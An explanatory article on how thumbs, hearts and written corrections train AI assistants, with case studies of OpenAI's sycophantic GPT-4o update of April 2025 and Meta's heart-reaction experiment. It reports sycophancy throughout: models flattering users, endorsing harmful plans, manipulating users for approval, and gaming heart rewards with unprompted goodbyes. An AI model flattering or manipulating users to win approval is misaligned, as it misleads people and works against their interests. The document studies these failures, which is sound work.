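# Corrections versus approval: how different kinds of user feedback shape AI assistants

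## How assistants learn from feedback, and how a verdict differs from a correction

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies behind these assistants train them partly on how people respond to the replies. Much of that feedback consists of verdicts, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart, or a choice between two answers, which show only whether someone liked the whole response or thought it was right. Companies also log engagement signals, which are user actions they treat as signs of approval, such as clicking, continuing the conversation or returning the next day. A correction names a specific error, with or without the right answer, and usually comes in the user's follow-up message or as an edit to the text. Verdicts are plentiful and easy to collect, while corrections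 contain more information but take developers more work to train on, and both can be mistaken.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token. The resulting pre-trained, or base, model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

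Developers then fine-tune the base model on questions paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). Every token of the answer is a target, so each example specifies the desired output in full.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own responses, a person or program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in this order, with scores that reflect correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. In one update, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fed directly into the scores. Training methods have since become more elaborate. Lambert describes large amounts of reinforcement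 learning on problems that a program can check, and a recent practice of training several specialist models and merging their skills into one.

### How a score changes the model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the basic policy-gradient update for a whole response, which in simplified notation is

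$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward signal, a number attached to the response, and the baseline $b(x)$ is roughly the reward that responses to this prompt usually receive. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more probable. Training moves them in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below. In the second case the response is a negative sample, and training makes it less likely. If a thumbs-up is coded as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, then without a baseline a thumbs-down would multiply the gradient by zero and change nothing.

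People cannot rate every response that reinforcement learning generates, so developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. The standard data are pairs: someone is shown two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ into the probability that a judge prefers response $i$:

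$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

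Nothing in this process measures whether a response is true. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. The reward model also gives the whole text a single score, so an annotator's preference for one sentence becomes a score for the entire response.

### One wrong day in five sentences

Suppose that a user asks for a short account of the Normandy landings and gets this answer:

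The Normandy landings began on 6 June 1944 and opened the Allied invasion of German-occupied western Europe. Troops came ashore on five beaches, code-named Utah, Omaha, Gold, Juno and Sword. General Dwight Eisenhower held supreme command. Allied forces entered Paris in late August.

The sixth of June 1944 was a Tuesday. Everything else is right. The user might react in any of five ways:

| Reaction | What reaches training | Does it locate the error? | Does it supply the right day? |
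|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | A low score for the whole answer | No | No |
| The user leaves | Nothing, or a low score if the developer counts leaving as disapproval | No | No |
| "That's wrong" | A complaint about the truth of the answer | No | No |
| "It was Tuesday, not Thursday" | The error and its replacement, in words | Yes | Yes |
| An edited answer | The full text with one word changed | Yes, by comparison with the original | Yes |

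Leaving is the hardest of these to interpret, because the user may have given up or may have got what they came for. "That's wrong" is a little more specific than a thumbs-down, which people also press over tone or length, but it is still a verdict on the whole answer.

If answers to this prompt earn 0.8 on average and this one gets a thumbs-down, scored as 0, the formula multiplies the gradient by −0.8. The log-probability of the response is a sum over its tokens, so the same −0.8 multiplies the terms for "Thursday", "Eisenhower" and "Juno". *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes this equal credit as standard in methods such as GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores a group of responses to one prompt against each other. The problem grows with the length of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how to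 determine which actions deserve credit or blame, considers assistants that carry out long tasks with software tools, where one wrong call early on gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

Equal weights still change some tokens more than others. The push on a token's own score inside the model is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave that token. If the model gave "Eisenhower" a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. If it gave "Thursday" 0.4, the push is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Much of the penalty therefore falls where the model was uncertain, which may well include the weekday. But the model was also uncertain about the order of the sentences and the choice of "came ashore" over "landed", so these are penalized too, even though they weren't wrong.

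Repetition helps too. If the model answers the prompt many times, and the answers with "Tuesday" earn thumbs up while those with "Thursday" earn thumbs down, the accidental blame on wording tends to average out while the blame on the weekday adds up. In a live product, a user usually sees one answer and gives at most one verdict, so the averaging has to happen across conversations. Some algorithms divide the credit more finely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for this stage, trains another model to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come, but it learns those estimates from whole-response rewards.

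### How much one verdict can hold

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if one outcome is rare. If one answer in twenty gets a thumbs-down, the average is about 0.29 bits. Identifying the wrong sentence in a five-sentence answer takes 2.3 bits if all are equally likely to be wrong, and picking the right day from the remaining six takes 2.6. The message "it was Tuesday, not Thursday" identifies both the error and the right day. Verdicts could do the same only over several rounds of well-chosen questions, which nobody asks users. *STRIDE* (2026) makes the related point that scores are many-to-one. An answer with the wrong day and an answer with the wrong commander can get the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which error occurred.

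Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that fine-tuning on example text supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy-gradient method supplies a roughly constant amount per response, regardless of length. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Training a small add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. This result fits the estimate, though a small add-on might also suffice for other reasons.

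A reward can be useful even if it carries only one bit of information. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that pre-training supplies a great deal of information about the wrong objective, predicting the next token, whereas a reward gives information directly about success at the task. That is a fair defence of rewards from a program that checks a mathematical answer. It applies to a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to the extent that the answers users like are the good ones.

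### Negative feedback and corrective feedback

Feedback can be positive or negative, and it can be a verdict or a correction. People often confuse these two distinctions. A thumbs-down is negative but corrects nothing. An edited answer corrects the text without rating it, and a user who changed one word may have thought the rest was excellent. A user who writes "It was Tuesday, not Thursday" rejects one word and supplies the right one. A developer can therefore train a model on many negative samples, using a loss that only makes bad answers less likely, without ever showing it a right answer. Training on wrong answers paired with their corrected versions does show the model right answers.

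The policy-gradient update uses a numerical score, not text, so a developer who turns the user's message into a score of 0 loses the correction. The edited answer is easier to use because the developer can fine-tune on it directly. That raises the probability of "Tuesday" after "They began on", but also the probability of the four sentences the user left unchanged and may never have checked.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods for training models on written feedback. Such feedback takes less work to write than a full example answer and, unlike a score, can locate an error, name a broken requirement or suggest a repair. In one method, the model answers, receives a critique and uses it to write a second answer. Training then makes that second answer more likely as a reply to the original prompt alone.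 Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the second answers but did little for the first, which are the ones users see. The new methods did better on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. However, the critiques in these experiments came from a judge model, and the method described here still weights each second answer by a numerical reward, so it supplements the verdict.

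In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much each extra piece of information in feedback helps a model fix an error. They took answers to hard questions, many about code and mathematics, and had a model plant one error in each, for instance by swapping a name or reversing a condition. A second model then revised the answer with no feedback, a bare statement that something was wrong, a description of the problem, or instructions for fixing it. Another model judged whether the error was gone.

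| Feedback given | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.85% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each increase in detail helped both models, but the smaller one gained far more. Even the bare complaint helped somewhat, presumably because a model told that there is an error can sometimes find it unaided. The experiment tested only immediate revision, with no change to the models' parameters, so the same ranking may not hold when developers train on such feedback.

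*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that a local critique, such as a correction, identifies a defect without showing how much it matters to the response as a whole. The wrong weekday hardly matters to someone who wanted the outline of the campaign, but it is a serious fault for someone writing a museum label. A verdict, such as a choice between two complete answers, does reflect that difference, though only crudely.

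### Three questions to ask of any feedback

Feedback signals differ in whether they locate the error, whether they supply the right answer, and whether the person or program giving them could tell if the answer was good. The table of reactions to the Normandy answer covers the first two differences. The third depends on who is responding and to what. A user who has no idea which day of the week 6 June 1944 was will probably give the answer a thumbs-up, and the update will then make the wrong day, "Thursday", more likely. A program that looks the date up in a calendar would catch the error every time, but it could not check whether the account was clear.

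A correction can be precise and still be wrong. The Allies planned the Normandy landings for Monday, 5 June 1944, but postponed them for a day because of the weather. A user who half remembers this might write "It was Monday the 5th". This message is as specific as a true correction, and a method that trains on it faithfully will teach the model a false date. The damage falls entirely on that one fact, whereas a mistaken thumbs-up or thumbs-down would spread it thinly over the whole answer.

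Some corrections are right for the person who makes them and for few others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, which the next person to ask for pasta may not want. The researchers had a model sort complaints and corrections from real conversations, and it classed only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1% of them.

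## Thumbs as an extra reward: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, after training it with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear even when it was untrue or against their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two posts about the episode, naming the thumbs reward as one of several possible causes.

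### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. This was a quick way to limit the damage, but it did not change the model's trained parameters. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

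In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on "short-term feedback" and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second post, dated 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" once combined. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

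OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward but otherwise unchanged, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs. It also did not publish figures for what the new reward improved and what it made worse, as Meta later did for Heart reactions.

### How a second reward can reverse the result

The relative weights of OpenAI's reward signals affect what the model learns. A new signal can change which answer training favours even if the existing signals go on giving the same scores. Suppose that a user plans to put her savings into a café whose expected takings would not cover the rent, and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. One possible answer points out the problem with the rent, while another congratulates her on her courage. The total reward is

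$$R = r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $w$ is the weight that the developer gives to the thumbs. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with $w=0.25$ | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| Total with $w=1$ | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total when $w(0.9-0.5)$ is greater than $0.8-0.6$, that is, when $w$ exceeds 0.5. The scores that each reward gives the two answers stay the same, and only the weight changes. Suppose the baseline is the average of the two totals. If the thumbs have no weight, the candid answer is 0.1 above the baseline and the flattering answer is 0.1 below. With $w=1$ these positions are reversed, so the candid answer becomes a negative sample.

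The same arithmetic shows how two changes can each look harmless but do damage together. With $w=0.3$, the thumbs give the flattering answer an extra 0.12, which leaves the candid one ahead by 0.08. Suppose an unrelated change to training narrows the gap in the primary reward from 0.2 to 0.1. On its own, this also leaves the candid answer ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.02.

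Even a lead that small can affect training. GRPO, for example, takes the difference between each answer's reward and the group average and divides it by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the higher-scoring answer therefore gets +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. Real groups are larger, and OpenAI did not disclose its algorithm, its weights or what its primary reward measured, so the example shows only that the company's explanation is arithmetically possible.

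If the user gives the candid answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI can't tell whether she objected to the figures, the tone or the news itself, and she doesn't supply a better answer. Most importantly, she rates the answer before she has signed a lease, when she can't know which advice will serve her better.

### Why the checks missed it

Before launching a model, OpenAI tested it with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and the company ran safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, it ran a small A/B test, which gave the new version to randomly chosen users and compared the results with those for the old one.

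The offline evaluations generally looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that suggests why ordinary tests can miss this sort of change. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

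The A/B test had a different weakness. Its measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so OpenAI relied partly on thumbs ratings to decide whether to release a model it had trained partly on them. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will probably do well in a test that counts them. Such a test can confirm that training raised the reward, but it can't independently show whether a higher reward means a better model.

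The users in the test liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these remarks against the favourable numbers and launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' comments were vague, but they pointed towards the part of the model's behaviour that had gone wrong, which a total of thumbs ratings could not do.

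### What OpenAI changed

Across the two posts, OpenAI announced changes to both training and release:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, can block a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' judgement are enough, even if the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
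- Some updates go first to users who volunteer for an "alpha" phase and give feedback directly.
- Training methods and system prompts explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.
- Long-term satisfaction gets heavy weight when the company collects and uses feedback.
- Users get more control over how ChatGPT behaves, including a choice of default personalities.
- The company announces even minor updates and lists their known limitations.

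OpenAI did not say it would stop training on thumbs. It still described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might eventually capture the café owner's regret. But by then she would have had many more conversations with ChatGPT, and her dissatisfaction would be even harder to trace to a particular answer than a thumbs-down on the day. The alpha phase looks more promising for identifying faults, because volunteers can describe them in words.

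### Do people favour agreeable answers?

OpenAI's account depends on its claim that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but it published no data to support this. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already looked for such a bias in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to like it. They also frequently repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

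To test whether human ratings might be responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 choices from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature influenced the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses also did better, other things being equal.

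Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

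Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, biased praise and repeated mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

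The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's misconception. People who ask for advice about their own lives have more at stake, and OpenAI admitted after the rollback that it had not focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this use in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested 11 models: four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

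On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The Decoder quotes GPT-4o's reply to a writer who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins: "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". The models endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, some of them dishonest or illegal. Overall, the paper reports that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This seems to be an average of the three figures (48, 51 and 47) in percentage points, since a relative increase over the Reddit community's 0% would be undefined.

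Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones.

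| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In the experiment on tone and in the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer who used these ratings as approval signals would have scored the more harmful replies higher.

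The experiments measured opinions and intentions right after one exchange, not thumbs ratings in a product the participants used every day. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Even so, the results fit OpenAI's account better than the crowdworkers' choices do. People can often recognize a well-explained correction of a factual error, but they like to hear that they behaved well.

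*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a large study from Meta, suggests that people's overall preference for agreement is weak. The study used a language model to grade how agreeable the responses were in three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

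The averages hide a large difference on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three groups, the Chatbot Arena voters most resemble people who give a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT, since they are real users choosing for themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that rewarding agreement with users who are right may still teach a model to agree with users whether or not they are right, but they did not test this by training a model on these choices.

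The Meta researchers did train a model on rewards from an AI judge, without any thumbs. This is relevant to the GPT-4o update because OpenAI had also been adjusting the model's default personality, and it wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness. For each value, they used a model to help write one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. A small Llama model trained with the first set agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often on average, and 5.98 points more often for supportiveness. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. A developer can evidently make a model somewhat more sycophantic without using thumbs, which is one more reason not to attribute the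 whole GPT-4o failure to them.

### How sycophantic are current assistants?

Developers now publish some measurements of sycophancy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for the earlier Opus 5. Wu and colleagues, who report these figures, note that they come from about 4,000 automated investigations per model and can't be converted into a percentage of everyday conversations. Anthropic described sycophancy in the smaller Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. Replacing praise for every plan with discouragement would not make an assistant better at judging plans.

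OpenAI now requires models based on GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before wide internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains this rule mainly by the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously, so the rule is not a direct result of the GPT-4o affair. A test of emotional reliance among users under 18 is closer to the concerns of 2025, and Astra did better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But emotional reliance differs from sycophancy, and a model could encourage less of it while still praising bad plans.

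Independent tests cover more companies but lag behind model releases. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models, and two tests of how various models respond to users' objections ranked them differently. In the widest recent comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,300 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the messages were meant to elicit agreement, these rates are a poor guide to how often users encounter sycophancy, but their spread shows that sycophancy is not inevitable in AI assistants.

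All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given a short user profile just before the message. The increase averaged 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. After the 2025 rollback, OpenAI had reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles in Meta's test were synthetic, and the developers' own memory features may work differently, but a consistent increase across 14 models makes a broad effect more plausible.

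Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0%). In the human choices that the same researchers analysed, the preference for validating answers was also stronger when the user was less open. So the people who most need a candid answer may be the most likely to rate it poorly. In an experiment with simulated thumbs, models learned to manipulate a minority of users to win their approval.

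## Heart reactions as a reward: Meta's live experiment

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI did not provide for its thumbs reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight training gave to heart reactions, then tested all three on users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The model received more hearts as their weight increased, but its helpfulness score fell and it began saying goodbye to users who were not ending the conversation.

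### Why hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to give it a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues chose this signal because there were still enough hearts to train on, their meaning seemed clear, and people who gave them were more likely to come back.

The evidence for the last point is a logistic regression on new users, which counted someone as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day. It adjusted for how many prompts they sent and how many images they generated on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 1.08 times the odds of being retained. The corresponding figure was 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down.

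These effects are small. A user with a 20% chance of staying has odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 1.08 raises the chance to 21.3%. Ten points is also a very large increase for a reaction that only 0.1% of messages receive. Most importantly, the figures are correlations. Someone who likes the chatbot on the first day may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. If so, a model that received more hearts wouldn't necessarily retain more users. Han and colleagues did not train on retention itself, which they considered much harder to predict from a response.

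Such a rare reaction carries very little information per message. For a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, the average in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With $p=0.001$ this comes to about 0.011 bits per message, so it takes about 88 messages to provide as much information as one verdict equally likely to go either way. A heart provides about 10 bits, but a message without one provides only 0.0014 bits. These figures are upper limits on what the developer learns about the response, since a heart may depend partly on the user's mood or habits.

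### Predicting who will give a heart

Han and colleagues built a reward model from one million examples of real use. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label $s$ of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. At the natural rate, a million messages would include about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the data, which raised the average information per label to 0.47 bits.

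They started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its output layer with one that estimates the probability $p$ of a heart, which they call P[Love]. Training lowered the loss

$$-\big[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\big].$$

If the model predicts a 0.1 probability that a response will get a heart, the loss is 2.30 if the response got one and 0.11 if it didn't.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this one doesn't need two responses to the same prompt, so it can be used with hearts, which come from unrelated conversations. The drawback is that users may leave a heart because of the topic or an earlier answer, and the reward model has to separate those effects from that of the response itself. To estimate how much this might reduce accuracy, the researchers took Anthropic's public helpfulness data, randomly discarded one response from each pair and labelled the remaining ones as accepted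 or rejected. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers. However, annotators had judged every pair in that dataset, whereas Meta's users choose whether to react.

The finished reward model was good at predicting hearts. In 5,000 later conversations, its AUROC was 0.85, which means a randomly chosen message with a heart would outscore one without 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users.

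### What a missing heart means

Labelling a response 0 because it got no heart treats silence as disapproval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse this problem for signals such as copying a response. They write the observed reaction as

$$Y=Y^{*}\cdot T,$$

where $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user likes the response and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to react. A 0 can therefore come from a satisfied user who did nothing. Some kinds of response also prompt more reactions than others, however good they are. People often copy an answer to a factual question, for example, but rarely copy a line of conversation.

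Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with a correct train time from the assistant, and one in 2,000 of those gives it a heart. Suppose also that 70% like a warm goodbye, and one in 200 of those gives it a heart. The train time then earns hearts from 0.045% of users and the goodbye from 0.35%, nearly eight times as many, although fewer people liked it. The absence of a heart is almost meaningless, since it lowers the chance that a user was satisfied with the train time only from 90% to 89.995%.

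Wang and colleagues propose training one estimator for whether users like a response and another for whether they react. Each response without a reaction counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. This produced more accurate reward models in experiments where the researchers hid some of the known ratings to imitate missing reactions. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the estimated probabilities are right, which is hard to check in a live product. For example, hearts on 0.045% of responses could equally mean that users liked 90% of responses and reacted to one in 2,000 of those, or that they liked 9% and reacted to one in 200.

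### Three models and a million prompts each

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards: P[Love], a helpfulness reward model based on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and a safety reward model trained to penalize harmful responses. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

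Training used best-of-N sampling, in which the model wrote four answers to each prompt and the update made the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty limited how far the model could drift from its starting point. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The safety reward used difficult requests, the helpfulness reward used a mixture of annotators' and users' prompts, and the heart reward used users' prompts. If the model learned a bad habit from the heart prompts, the helpfulness reward could therefore restrain it mainly through updates on other prompts, not by lowering the score of the offending answer.

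Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and recorded hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
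| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals correspond to increases of 0.7 to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7 to 37.4% for the aggressive one. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give several hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. This matters little for the aggressive version, but it could make the moderate version's gain indistinguishable from chance.

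The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages don't suit these scores, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. If the table shows raw scores, the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25) and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07). So the loss was real but modest. The paper's introduction reports up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 28% came from the version that lost the most helpfulness.

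The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their average length hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a response that P[Love] scored higher wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where tone presumably matters more than in factual lookups.

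### How the model learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version tended to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it replied each time with a minor variation on "Bye! Take care". Han and colleagues found this most often when the prompt was unclear or contained no instruction. In a comparison of the moderate version with the baseline, a user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation. In the answer with the higher heart score, the assistant said hello, said it had been nice chatting, and wished the user a wonderful day.

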